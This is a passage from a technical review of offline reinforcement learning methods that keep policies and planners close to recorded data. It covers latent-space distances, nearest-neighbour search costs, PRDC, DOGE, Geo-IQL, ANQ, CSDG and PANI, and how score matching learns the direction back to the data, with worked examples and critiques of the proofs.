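Measuring distance between latents, the short lists of numbers into which many world models compress images, avoids the pixel problem, but a network trained to predict has no particular reason to space its latents evenly. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, correct for this by using the model itself. Their encoder turns a state-action pair into a latent z, and a decoder f turns z into a predicted next state. They define the distance between two latents as the length of the shortest curve z(t) between them, measured by how far the decoder's output moves along it:

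d(z₁, z₂) = min ∫ ‖(d/dt) f(z(t))‖ dt.

The length of a step in latent space is how far it moves the decoder's predicted next state, so a latent step of 0.1 that moves the prediction by 5 has length 5. For a small step v, this length is √(vᵀJᵀJv), where J holds the derivatives of the decoder's mean prediction. The decoder also outputs a standard deviation, and a second term of the same form lengthens paths along which that standard deviation changes quickly. Tennenholtz and Mannor also average over several decoders to capture epistemic uncertainty. The penalty is the average distance to the five nearest records.

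In a grid world of four rooms, this distance followed the route an agent would have to walk, while the raw coordinates treated states on opposite sides of a wall as close. The curved distance gave a higher return than Euclidean distance between latents on eight of nine D4RL datasets. Tennenholtz and Mannor suggest that Euclidean distance does fairly well on these tasks because their geometry is close to Euclidean, but that does not easily explain the gap on a medium-quality dataset for a walking robot, where the two distances gave returns of 1,269 and 312. They also report a clear advantage for the curved distance in simulated driving, with only five recorded episodes per task. Using the curved distance made the method about five times slower than using the decoder's predicted variance as the penalty.

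In newer world models, latent Euclidean distance can be unreliable far from the goal. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies LeWM, whose planner looks for actions that bring the predicted latent close to the latent of a goal image. In a task with two rooms and a doorway, latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true path length for positions within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole space. The researchers then linked each training latent to its near neighbours and used the shortest path through this network as the distance. Success on the farthest goals rose from 27% to 95%, and on a robot-arm task from 81% to 100%.

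These distances are measured to a goal, but they are also relevant to measuring distance to the data. A distance-to-data penalty mostly compares a point with its nearest records, where latent distance is most reliable. When a point is far from all the records, latent distance may be a poor measure of how unfamiliar it is. Accurate predictions do not guarantee useful latent distances. In the experiments of *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), choosing the world model with the lowest prediction loss favoured models whose latent distances were worse for planning.

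*DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested distance to the data directly by taking a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model and measuring how far each camera image was from its ten nearest training images. The score was the probability that a failed run lay further from the data than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance. Over two simulated benchmarks and two real tasks, the score averaged 0.82 with features from the policy's image encoder and 0.57 with features from the language model's output. Replacing nearest neighbours with a fitted normal distribution in the encoder's features gave 0.71, so the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of formula. The nearest-neighbour distance in the encoder's features scored lowest, at 0.66, on a task with a pen lid, where grasps that looked correct often slipped and the camera showed little difference. The test compares images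 without actions, and it predicts task failure rather than model error.

*CLAW* (2026) makes nearness a hard constraint. Its planner replaces each proposed latent action with its nearest neighbour in a reference set before running the world model. The replacement ignores the current state, as PRDC would with β set to zero, so the model can still be given a familiar latent action in a state where that action is unfamiliar.

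### The cost of searching

Comparing a query with every record takes about M × N operations for N records with M coordinates each. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates, so searching a million records takes about 23 million operations. PRDC updates its policy at every second training step and runs one search for each of 256 states per update, or 128 million searches over a million training steps.

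Ran and colleagues use a KD-tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two along one coordinate. The search can then skip any region further away than the closest record found so far. This reduces the average search to about M log N steps, here 23 × 20 = 460, which is 50,000 times fewer. On one Hopper dataset, PRDC trained faster than CQL, a widely used conservative value method.

The saving can disappear in high dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) gives the example of 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where a typical query is 1.97 from its nearest neighbour. A KD-tree makes about 13 cuts to isolate one of 10,000 points. If each cut halves a different side of the cube, the query is at most 0.5 × √13 ≈ 1.80 from any region. That is less than 1.97, so the search cannot rule out any region and has to check every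 point.

Approximate search is faster than exact search but may miss the nearest record. Tennenholtz and Mannor used FAISS, a software library that runs such searches on graphics processors. Missing the nearest record is tolerable for a penalty because it can only make the distance too large. The Lipschitz bound still holds with the wrong neighbour, though it is usually looser.

Another option is to search before training starts. Dadashi and colleagues list the nearest recorded states for every state in the dataset. This took at most a couple of hours on about 50 processors for two million transitions. During training, they compare a proposed action only with the actions recorded in those states. Wanjari stores the penalty itself for each recorded state-action pair, so training only has to look it up. Neither table helps a planner whose dynamics model produces new states, because those states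 have no entry.

### Training a network to output the distance

A planner could avoid the search by using a network that outputs the distance directly. Suh and colleagues drew points from a region covering the data, computed the smoothed distance at each, and trained a network to reproduce it at any noise level. Each training target requires a sum over the whole dataset, so with a million records, a batch of 2,048 points means computing about two billion distances.

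Ordinary training avoids this much computation by using a random sample of the data at each step. This works because the usual loss is an average, and a random sample's average is an unbiased estimate of it. But a random 1% of the records contains the true nearest neighbour only 1% of the time, and otherwise the minimum distance computed from the sample is normally too large. The softmin has the same upward bias at small σ. On a million cart-pole records, Suh and colleagues could not train the network to perform well in a reasonable time. A KD-tree would probably have made the targets quick to compute here, at least at small σ, because a cart-pole has only four state coordinates and one action.

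Some learned distances have training targets that take much less computation to obtain. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) trains a network to predict how many steps separate two states in the same recorded trajectory, which can be read directly from the log. The network gives the distance between two chosen states, so finding the distance to the whole dataset would still require a search. Suh and colleagues instead train a network to output the gradient of the smoothed distance, which they can do from small batches.

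## How do distance penalties constrain a learned policy or value function?

A planner computes the distance penalty every time it chooses a plan. A method that trains a policy or a Q function can instead apply the penalty during training, and the trained policy then usually acts without using the dataset. The penalty can be applied to the rewards, the policy's objective or the Q function's targets, and this choice affects what it can prevent.

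### A decision problem built from neighbours

Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, put the penalty in the rewards of a simplified decision problem made directly from the records. Actions come from a short list, such as "push left" and "push right". To predict what follows action a in state s, the method finds the k records that have the same action and the closest states. It assumes that the system moves to one of those records' next states, each with probability 1/k, and sets the reward to

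r̃(s,a) = (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − λdᵢ),

where rᵢ is a neighbour's reward and dᵢ its distance. Two neighbours with rewards of 1 and 3 at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 give a reward of 1.6 if λ is 1, and −2 if λ is 10.

Every predicted next state comes from the dataset, so a standard algorithm can solve the problem exactly by updating each recorded state's value from the values of its successors. The solution can still exploit errors, because the real system may be unable to reach a next state that was recorded from a slightly different starting point, and a plan can string many such jumps together. The penalty subtracts reward for each jump.

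Shrestha and colleagues tested this on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, with 100,000 transitions from each of three sources: random policies, a well-trained policy, and a mixture of good and noisy policies. Without a penalty, the learned policy performed extremely poorly on all three datasets. With a very large λ, the policy stayed as close to the recorded data as possible, which worked on the well-trained policy's data but failed on the other two datasets. Between these extremes, the choice of λ made little difference.

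### PRDC: a pull towards the nearest recorded pair

DeepAveragers treats different actions as infinitely far apart, which rules out continuous actions. PRDC, the method of Ran and colleagues, allows them. It builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q networks and uses the lower of their estimates. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw 256 transitions from the dataset.
2. Move both Q networks towards the usual temporal-difference target, with a little noise added to the next action.
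3. On every second round, let the policy propose an action π(s) in each sampled state, and find the record (ŝ, â) nearest to (s, π(s)).
4. Adjust the policy to raise Q(s, π(s)) − λd_β(s, π(s)), where d_β is the distance with states multiplied by β.

The weight λ is the average size of the Q values in the batch, divided by a constant that Ran and colleagues set to 2.5 for Hopper. If the Q values average 250, λ is 100, so an action one unit further from the data needs a predicted total reward at least 100 higher to be preferred. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both the Q values and λ by ten, so the balance between the Q value and the distance penalty stays the same.

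The state s is fixed, so the penalty can only move the action. The gradient of d_β with respect to the action a is (a − â)/d_β, where â is the action in the nearest record, so stepping against the gradient moves a straight towards â. This pull is strongest when the nearest record has the same state, and weaker when the states differ. The Q networks have no penalty of their own, but they benefit indirectly because their targets use the policy's actions.

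Ran and colleagues also tried pulling the policy towards the average action of the two or four nearest records. This rarely helped and made training less stable. They suspect this was because some of the neighbours' actions were poor. An average can also fall into a gap between recorded actions, as 0 does in the steering example.

### The lineworld experiment

Ran and colleagues built a small environment to test whether PRDC can use a good action that the data contain only in other states. Lineworld is a row of 102 cells. The agent starts at the left end, moves by up to 1 per step in either direction, and earns a reward of 100 only on reaching the right end. An episode lasts at most 105 steps, so the agent has to move right at nearly full speed throughout. The recorded actions are all −1 or +1:

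| Dataset | Recorded states | Share of +1 | BEAR | TD3+BC | PRDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | every cell | 99% | solved | solved | solved |
| Medium | odd cells | 50% | failed | solved | solved |
| Hard | odd cells | 1% | failed | failed | solved |
| Superhard | every cell | 1% in odd cells, none in even cells | failed | failed | solved |

A method counted as solving a dataset only if it reached the goal in all 50 test episodes, ten for each of five training runs. BEAR is designed to keep the policy within the support of the data by comparing actions sampled from the policy with recorded ones. On the medium dataset, BEAR chose actions near 0, the average of −1 and +1. TD3+BC adds a penalty to TD3 when the policy's action differs from the one recorded in the same state. On the hard dataset, TD3+BC always chose −1. Ran and colleagues attribute these results to the rare reward, which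 they say gave the Q function too little influence relative to the constraints.

The superhard result depends on how PRDC measures distance. In cell 2 the data contain only −1, but cell 3 contains a few examples of +1. If the policy proposes an action a in cell 2, its distance to the −1 in that cell is a + 1, and its distance to a +1 in cell 3 is √(β² + (1 − a)²). The +1 is closer when a is greater than β²/4. With β = 1, the penalty therefore pulls proposals above 0.25 towards +1 and proposals below 0.25 towards −1. The Q function has to move the action past 0.25, after which the penalty helps to hold it at +1. If β were above 2, the penalty would pull every proposal in cell 2 towards −1. Normalising the states would raise this limit, because it brings neighbouring cells closer together.

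Lineworld suits PRDC because moving right is correct in every cell and an action taken from a neighbouring cell is always safe. However, the theorem that Ran and colleagues offer in support of PRDC does not cover Lineworld. Under the theorem, the policy's action has nearly the same Q value as any action the behaviour policy would take in that state. The proof requires the behaviour policy's actions to change smoothly from state to state, but in Lineworld's odd cells the behaviour policy takes two opposite actions in the same state.

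To test whether the penalty reduces overestimation, Ran and colleagues trained PRDC and plain TD3 for a million steps on medium-quality Hopper data. Every 5,000 steps they took ten starting states, recorded the average Q value of the policy's actions there, and ran the policy in the simulator to find the true values. PRDC overestimated much less than TD3. This test covered only starting states on one dataset, and the policy is least likely to have drifted in those states. They also trained four other algorithms for 3,000 steps and found that returns were higher when the policy's actions were closer to the data. That is weaker evidence for the penalty, because a policy early in training tends to be bad and far from the data.

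### DOGE: a cap on average distance

DOGE, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces the search with a network g(s, â). For each recorded pair (s, a), training draws random actions â from the whole action range and fits g(s, â) to the distance ‖a − â‖. Because the best fit to many distances under squared error is their mean, g(s, â) approximates the average distance from â to the actions recorded in state s. DOGE needs less computation than Suh and colleagues' learned distance because it learns an average instead of a minimum, so each training target takes only one subtraction.

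This can differ greatly from the distance to the nearest one. The table shows both for a state where the recorded actions are −1 and +1, first in equal numbers and then with −1 making up 95%:

| Action | Nearest-point distance | DOGE, equal numbers | DOGE, 95% at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.45 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.9 |

If the two actions appear equally often in the data, DOGE's distance is 1 everywhere between them, because moving towards one means moving away from the other by the same amount. The distance therefore doesn't distinguish the gap from the recorded actions. If one action is rarer, the problem is worse, because the distance is smaller in the empty middle than at the rarer action. For example, if the data contain more cases of steering left round a tree than right, the distance is smaller for driving straight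 into the tree than for steering right.

DOGE then trains the policy to maximise Q while keeping the average of g(s, π(s)) at or below a cap G, the average of g over the recorded actions. The penalty weight λ automatically rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls towards zero when it doesn't. With equal numbers, G is 1, so every action from −1 to +1 satisfies the cap. With the 95% split, G is 0.19. If every state were like this one and the policy acted the same way in all of them, it would have to stay between −1.09 and −0.9, which is close to copying the common action. Ran and colleagues also criticise DOGE for still being limited by the behaviour policy's proportions. Because the cap applies to an average over states, the policy can also move far from the data in a few states if it stays close in the others.

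Li and colleagues present g as an upper bound on the distance to the centroid, the average recorded action. The bound is correct but can be loose. In the equal case, the centroid is 0, where the distance is 0 but g is 1. They also prove that the gradient of g pulls an action outside the convex hull back towards it. DOGE ignores gaps inside the hull because Li and colleagues assume that Q functions interpolate well, so its safety depends on that assumption.

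They set the cap at the 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of g in each batch. The tightest cap hurt performance because it excluded near-optimal policies, and the looser ones did relatively well. Changing the number of random actions per record from 10 to 30 mattered less.

### Geo-IQL: a penalty on sparse records

Geo-IQL, from Wanjari's Geometric Pessimism work, adds a distance penalty to implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that never evaluates unrecorded actions. IQL fits a value V(s) to the Q values of recorded actions using expectile regression, a form of least squares that weights errors in one direction more heavily. IQL weights underestimates more heavily, which moves V(s) towards the best recorded action's value. The Q function then learns from the target r + γV(s′), and the policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

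Before training, Geo-IQL gives every recorded pair a raw score, its average distance to the ten nearest records. The lowest-scoring 30% receive no penalty. For the others, the algorithm subtracts the 30th-percentile score from the raw score and divides the result by a typical deviation to get a standardised score U. The new reward is

r′ = r − λ(2 − 1.5/(1 + U)) U.

The bracketed term raises the penalty weight from λ/2 near the threshold towards 2λ for isolated pairs. The penalty is 1.25λ for a pair with U = 1 and 6.8λ for one with U = 4.

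The algorithm looks up penalties only for recorded pairs, although Wanjari describes the penalty as taking effect when the agent drifts into OOD regions. Seventy per cent of the observed transitions can lose reward. The penalty discourages actions with few similar records, which can be sensible when their outcomes are noisy, but it penalises a rare, excellent manoeuvre as heavily as a rare mistake. It affects unseen actions only through what the Q network generalises from similar recorded actions. IQL does not use the values of unseen actions in its targets, so Geo-IQL's improvement over IQL on Hopper data cannot come from keeping inflated values out of those targets.

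### Neighbourhoods that adapt to the quality of an action

IQL's caution has a price: if good actions are rare in the data, there is little good behaviour to imitate. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the Q function's targets use actions a short way from recorded ones. The method, ANQ, sets the radius around a recorded action a to

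ε exp(−αA(s,a)),

where A(s,a) is the action's advantage, meaning how far its value exceeds V(s). With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, an action with an advantage of −1 has a radius of 0.27, and one with an advantage of +1 has a radius of 0.037. A poor action thus gets a wider search for something better, and a good one stays almost fixed.

ANQ carries out the search with an auxiliary network that takes a recorded pair and outputs a shift δ. Training adjusts it to maximise

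Q(s, a + δ) − λ exp(αA(s,a)) ‖δ‖.

Expectile regression over the shifted actions then gives V(s), which is used to compute the Q function's targets, as in IQL. Finally, the policy learns to imitate the shifted actions instead of the recorded ones.

The radius ε does not appear in this objective, so training discourages long shifts but does not forbid them. If Q rises by less than λ exp(αA) per unit of distance in every direction, the best shift is zero. If Q rises faster in some direction, the best shift continues until the slope falls below that level, however far away that is. A steep but false rise in Q can therefore move the action far outside the intended neighbourhood. The ablation results are consistent with this: as Mao and colleagues lowered λ, the learned Q values rose and in some runs diverged, while performance first improved and then declined.

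Mao and colleagues prove that neighbourhoods of recorded actions approximate the support if enough actions are recorded in a single state. For a six-dimensional action spread evenly over the range −1 to 1, a radius of 0.1 would require more than 64 million records of that state, but continuous datasets usually have only one record per state.

The main robustness test used mixtures of expert and random data in various proportions. ANQ generally did better than CQL, IQL and SPOT (which uses a density model to keep the policy inside the support), and its lead grew as the share of expert data shrank. Adaptive radii also beat a uniform radius. Another test randomly discarded transitions from AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which an ant-like robot walks through a maze. ANQ beat IQL and SPOT at nearly all discard rates.

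These results support searching more widely around poor actions, since those have more room for improvement, but nothing suggests that the Q function is more accurate near them than near good ones. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not be the best and suggest adding a measure of uncertainty.

### Convex hulls and their surroundings

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, worry about underestimating good actions that are missing from the data. They define a region that includes the dataset's convex hull and every point within a fixed distance of it. Recorded state-action pairs receive ordinary temporal-difference updates. For an unrecorded action inside the region, the method moves the Q estimate towards the Q value of a nearby recorded action in the same state, whether the estimate was too high or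 too low.

Part of the argument for the region's safety is that a continuous Q function is uniformly continuous on it, so close enough actions have similar values. This is true on any closed and bounded set, so it is no reason to favour the convex hull. The argument also relies on the same property for the true Q function, which need not be continuous. Even with continuity, an action's value can be inferred this way only if the data contain a close enough action. In the steering example, the data contain no action close to 0, and the value of steering left is a poor guide to the value of hitting the tree.

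Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, use a narrower version of the region, built from the actions in the k nearest recorded states. Their algorithm, CSDG, takes the policy's action in the next state and makes two noisy copies of it, one with small noise and one with larger noise. It averages their Q values to get Q̃(s′), and mixes the result with the value V(s′) that IQL would use:

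y = r + γ[(1 − w)V(s′) + wQ̃(s′)].

The weight w limits how much of an unseen action's error enters each target. In the earlier five-action example, the best recorded action had an estimate of 9.5 and the overestimated action D had 13. With w = 0.25, r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the target is 10.3, compared with an ordinary target of 12.7 and a correct target of 10. The error can still accumulate over repeated updates. If the two values differ by at most e once training has settled, then under Yang and colleagues' bound the final Q function can differ from the one learned with w = 0 by up to γwe/(1 − γ), which is about 25e when w = 0.25 and γ = 0.99.

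CSDG never computes the hull during training. It centres the noise on the policy's action, so if that action is outside the hull, the noisy copies probably will be too. A separate term keeps the policy near the data by making it imitate recorded actions with high advantages.

Yang and colleagues added CSDG to IQL on nine locomotion datasets, and the average normalised score rose from 76.9 to 84.1. With XQL, which also learns only from recorded actions, it rose from 80.6 to 86.6. The size of the larger noise mattered most in the large mazes, where the average score was 45.9 with the smallest setting, 58.6 with a moderate one and 40.1 with the largest. Yang and colleagues chose the noise and w separately for each task. They note that the algorithm does not track how far its noisy actions are from recorded ones.

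### PANI: training the Q function on noisy actions

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection*, apply the distance penalty to unseen actions directly and without a search. Their method, PANI, takes a recorded action a, adds noise to get a′, and trains Q(s, a′) towards

y − ‖a − a′‖²,

where y is the ordinary target for the recorded action. The algorithm knows the distance because it created the noise. Many recorded actions can produce the same a′, so the Q function learns an average of their penalised targets, with more weight on the actions most likely to have produced it.

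Oh and Lee illustrate this with two recorded actions, −1 with a reward of 0 and +1 with a reward of 1. If each episode ends after one action and the noise is Gaussian, their formula gives these values:

| Action | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.16 |

At the lower noise level, the recorded actions keep their true values, and actions between them get lower values than either. At the higher level, targets from −1 reach as far as +1 and lower its value. These targets affect the action 1.25 less, so the highest value moves outside the data. With too little noise, training seldom reaches distant actions, so their values stay overestimated. Oh and Lee address this with a hybrid noise distribution that mixes small and large scales and includes some uniformly random actions. It was less sensitive to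 the chosen noise level than Gaussian or Laplace noise.

To measure the effect, Oh and Lee compared each recorded action with a uniformly random action in the same state and counted how often the random one had the higher Q value. On medium-quality Hopper data, this happened 37.9% of the time for TD3+BC and 3.6% for TD3 with PANI. On medium-quality HalfCheetah data, PANI reduced IQL's rate from 21.1% to 0.6%. Oh and Lee call this rate the probability of overestimation, but the test does not use true values, and a random action can actually be better than a mediocre recorded one. PANI also trains the Q function to give distant actions low values, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked as intended. PANI lengthened training only slightly, by 3% with TD3 and 9% with IQL over a million steps.

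### Where each method pulls

The methods differ most clearly in how they treat an action that falls between those in the data. The last column below shows how each method treats the action 0 in a state where the data contain only −1 and +1, in equal numbers.

| Method | What it changes | What it favours | Treatment of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAveragers | rewards in a model | actions recorded in similar states | excluded, as an action with no records |
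| PRDC | policy | the action in the nearest recorded pair | pulled to one side once Q tips the balance |
| DOGE | policy | actions with a low average distance to the records | allowed |
| Geo-IQL | rewards of recorded pairs | pairs with many close neighbours | never scored |
| ANQ | Q targets and policy | better actions near recorded ones | reached only if Q rises steeply |
| Yao and colleagues' method | Q values | values copied from neighbouring actions | inside the region, but with no close neighbour |
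| CSDG | Q targets and policy | recorded actions with high advantages | no distance penalty, but limited weight in targets |
| PANI | Q values | actions close to high-value records | value lowered |

PRDC and PANI come closest to penalising nearest-point distance in continuous action spaces. PRDC can use an action from a neighbouring state. This allowed it to solve lineworld, but β determines which states count as similar enough. PANI compares actions only within the recorded state, so it can draw on actions from other states only through the network's generalisation.

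Except for DeepAveragers, these methods all train on states from the dataset, so their penalties never have to correct states outside it. A planner routinely reaches such states, so it needs a penalty whose gradient can move both states and actions back towards the data.

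## How can a network learn the direction back to the data?

The gradient of smoothed distance shows how to move a state and an action back towards the data. A network can learn this gradient from small batches because smoothed distance is closely related to the probability density of data blurred with noise.

### Distance as a log density

Pick a record at random and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n coordinates. The density of the resulting point is the average of N bell curves, one around each record:

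p_σ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (2πσ²)^(−n/2) exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²).

The smoothed distance contains the same sum of exponentials, so taking the log and multiplying by −σ² gives

−σ² log p_σ(x) = d_σ(x)² + σ² log N + (n/2) σ² log(2πσ²) − C.

Only the first term on the right depends on x. Suh and colleagues prove this equivalence. Their constant has log(2πσ) where it should have log(2πσ²), but this misprint is harmless because the constant disappears from the gradient. What remains is

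s(x, σ) = ∇ log p_σ(x) = −∇d_σ(x)² / σ².

The left-hand side is the score function, the gradient of the log density. It therefore points downhill in smoothed distance, with its length divided by σ². Differentiating the softmin shows where that direction leads:

∇d_σ(x)² = x − m(x), with m(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ.

The weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) and add up to 1, so a full step downhill lands on m(x), a weighted average of the records. If σ is small, the nearest record has almost all the weight. If σ is very large, all the records have about the same weight, and m(x) is close to the dataset mean, which may be far from any record.

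### Training on added noise

Computing m(x) still takes a pass through the whole dataset. Denoising score matching avoids this by repeating three steps:

1. Draw a record x from the dataset.
2. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε and form the noisy point x′ = x + σε.
3. Give the network x′ and σ, and move its output towards (x − x′)/σ², which equals −ε/σ.

The target is the correction that would undo the noise, divided by σ². Several records could have produced the same noisy point, and the network's input does not identify which one did. The mean of the possible targets gives the lowest average squared error. By Bayes' rule, the probability that record xᵢ produced x′ equals the weight wᵢ from the smoothed distance. Averaging the targets with these weights gives (m(x′) − x′)/σ², which is the score.

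For example, suppose the data are the two points −1 and +1, σ = 0.5, and the noisy point is 0.2. If it came from +1, the target is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2. If it came from −1, the target is −1.2/0.25 = −4.8. The first case has probability 0.83, so the mean target is about 1.86, although no single training example has that target. The exact formula for the score gives the same number.

Pascal Vincent proved the general result in 2011, in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders*. Earlier score matching needed the derivative of each network output with respect to the matching input coordinate, which takes a lot of computation when there are many coordinates. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, turned Vincent's loss into a method for generating images. They trained one network for all noise levels by giving it σ as an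 input.

They also multiplied the loss at each noise level by σ². The targets are proportional to 1/σ, so without this factor the errors at σ = 0.01 would count about 400 times as much as those at σ = 0.2. The weighted loss is the average of ‖σs_θ(x′, σ) + ε‖², where s_θ is the network's output, so the targets are of similar size at every level. Suh and colleagues use the same loss.

Small batches are enough because each target involves only one record, whereas an exact smoothed distance involves all of them. But the targets are noisy, as the 3.2 and −4.8 show, so the network needs many examples to learn the average. For the cart-pole, Suh and colleagues made 400 passes through a million records.

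### Why learning the density first can fail

Another approach would be to train a network to output the log density and then differentiate it. One obstacle is that a density must integrate to 1, so an unrestricted network's exponentiated output would have to be divided by its integral over the whole space. Learning the score directly avoids this integral, because dividing a density by a constant does not change the gradient of its log.

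Even if the integral were easy to compute, a second problem would remain, because an accurate approximation of a function can still have an inaccurate slope. Suh and colleagues give the example of approximating f(x) by f(x) + α cos(ωx). The approximation is never wrong by more than α, but its slope can be wrong by αω. With α = 0.001 and ω = 1,000, the error in the function is at most 0.001, but the error in the slope reaches 1.

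Suppose f is half the squared distance to a single record at zero, so its slope at x is x. At a distance of 0.3, the true slope is 0.3, and the error in the slope can be more than three times as large. The ripples create about 300 local minima between −1 and +1, and gradient descent with small steps will probably stop at one of them instead of reaching the record. Ripples of this height would hardly affect a method that only compares the values of candidate plans.

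A good density model can have bad gradients, as the cosine example shows, but a gradient with small errors everywhere gives accurate changes in value over short paths. If the gradient is never wrong by more than 0.01, integrating it along a path of length 0.3 gives a change in value that is wrong by at most 0.003. We can't tell from the cosine example how often trained networks have ripples like these. Score matching also doesn't guarantee a small error at every point, because it minimises the average error.

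The score network outputs one number per coordinate, and nothing forces these numbers to be the gradient of any single function, so following them could in principle lead in a circle. Song and Ermon could have prevented this by training a scalar function and using its gradient, but they chose direct output to avoid computing higher-order derivatives. Direct output also gives the planner a direction but no penalty value, so the planner cannot directly compare the penalties of two finished plans.

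### What σ does to the gradient

With data at −1 and +1, the weighted average m(x) works out as tanh(x/σ²), so the gradient of the smoothed distance is

x − tanh(x/σ²).

Gradient descent stops where the gradient is zero, which is where the line y = x crosses the curve y = tanh(x/σ²). *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) describes this picture for a similar two-point problem. At zero, the line has a slope of 1 and the curve has a slope of 1/σ². If σ is 1 or more, they cross only at zero. If σ is less than 1, they also cross once on each side of zero, and zero becomes unstable, so any small displacement from it grows.

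The table shows what happens to a point that starts at 0.2 and follows the exact gradient in small steps.

| σ | Weighted average m(0.2) | Where descent ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0, very slowly |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The point ends next to the record at +1 when σ = 0.5, but when σ = 2 it ends at zero, midway between the records, where there is no data. In the steering example, the car would hit the tree straight ahead with the larger σ.

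Using a small σ from the start, which seems best from the table, would work well with exact gradients but causes problems when a network has to learn them. With σ = 0.05, the point 0.2 is 16 standard deviations from the nearer record, so the network gets almost no training examples near it. With σ = 0.5 it is only 1.6 standard deviations away, and noisy examples often land nearby. Increasing σ therefore makes the learned gradient reliable over a wider area, but the gradient then points towards an average instead of a record.

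Lowering σ gradually combines the two. Suppose the point at 0.2 takes ten steps at σ = 2, each going halfway to m(x). It ends at 0.0018, farther from +1 than it started. When σ is then lowered to 0.5, zero becomes unstable, and each of the first few half steps multiplies the point's distance from zero by about 2.5. After ten half steps at this σ, the point is at 0.95 and still moving towards +1.

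The point ended at +1 only because a displacement of 0.0018 remained after the first stage. A slightly larger error in the learned gradient could have sent it to −1. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) finds the same sensitivity in image generators, where the final sample depends almost entirely on random fluctuations around the noise level at which the middle becomes unstable. Gradually reducing the noise therefore leads to some record, but not necessarily the one nearest to the starting point.

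### Data stability

Suh and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call data stability. If gradient descent on the smoothed distance runs until it converges at each noise level in a sequence that shrinks to zero, the limit is almost surely a point in the dataset, given a random starting point and suitable step sizes.

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient is zero only where x = m(x), so every stationary point is a weighted average of records. As σ shrinks, the weights concentrate on the nearest record and the average converges to it. If several records tie for nearest, the average converges to their centre instead, but that point is a maximum or a saddle, which gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids.

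This argument has a gap because the resting point moves as σ shrinks, so the differences between its distances to the records can't be treated as fixed. For example, if the dataset contains −1 twice and +1 once, there is an unstable resting point at about +0.0035 when σ = 0.1. Its only nearest record is +1, but it converges to zero rather than to +1 as σ shrinks.

The conclusion still holds, because descent ends at minima, and a minimum cannot curve downwards in any direction. The curvature of the smoothed distance in a given direction is 1 − V/σ², where V is the variance of the records in that direction under the weights wᵢ, so V is at most σ² at any minimum. As σ goes to zero, V does too, and all the weight ends up on a single location in the data.

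The same argument also gives a bound when σ is above zero. Adding the variances over all n coordinates shows that every minimum is within σ√n of some record. In the two-point example with σ = 1, the bound is 1, which is exactly the distance from zero to either record. For HalfCheetah, which has 23 coordinates, the bound is 0.96 at σ = 0.2 and 0.048 at σ = 0.01.

Data stability applies only when distance is the whole objective. Adding a reward moves the resting point away from the record. Close to a record and at small σ, the squared penalty pulls the point back with strength λ times the distance. If the predicted reward rises by g per unit, the two balance at a distance of g/λ. With g = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the point settles half a unit from the record, however small σ becomes. A penalty on the unsquared distance pulls with constant strength λ, so it would hold the point on the record as long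 as g was below λ.

### When the learned gradient can be trusted

The theorem also assumes exact gradients, but a network only approximates them. Song and Ermon trained a network without added noise on points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane. The learned scores were reliable only near the cluster centres, because there were too few training points elsewhere. In a separate test on images, they could generate reasonable pictures after training with ten noise levels from 1 to 0.01, but not after training with 0.01 alone.

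In *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, Permenter and Yuan (2023) give a rule for matching the noise level to the distance from the data. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. They treat each stage as a gradient descent step on half the squared distance to the data. If the denoiser were perfect, lowering the noise level from σ to σ′ would move the point a fraction 1 − σ′/σ of the way to the data, so halving the noise level would halve the distance.

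Their analysis requires the distance to the data to stay close to σ√n. This is the typical length of a Gaussian noise vector with n coordinates, so most of the network's training at noise level σ uses points about that far from the data. For HalfCheetah, a σ of about 0.06 would suit a point 0.3 from the data. With more coordinates, the lengths of the noise vectors vary less relative to their average, so each noise level covers a narrower range of distances. This may be why Suh and colleagues used 232 levels, from 50 down to 0.01, in a task with 32 × 32 images, but only ten for D4RL.

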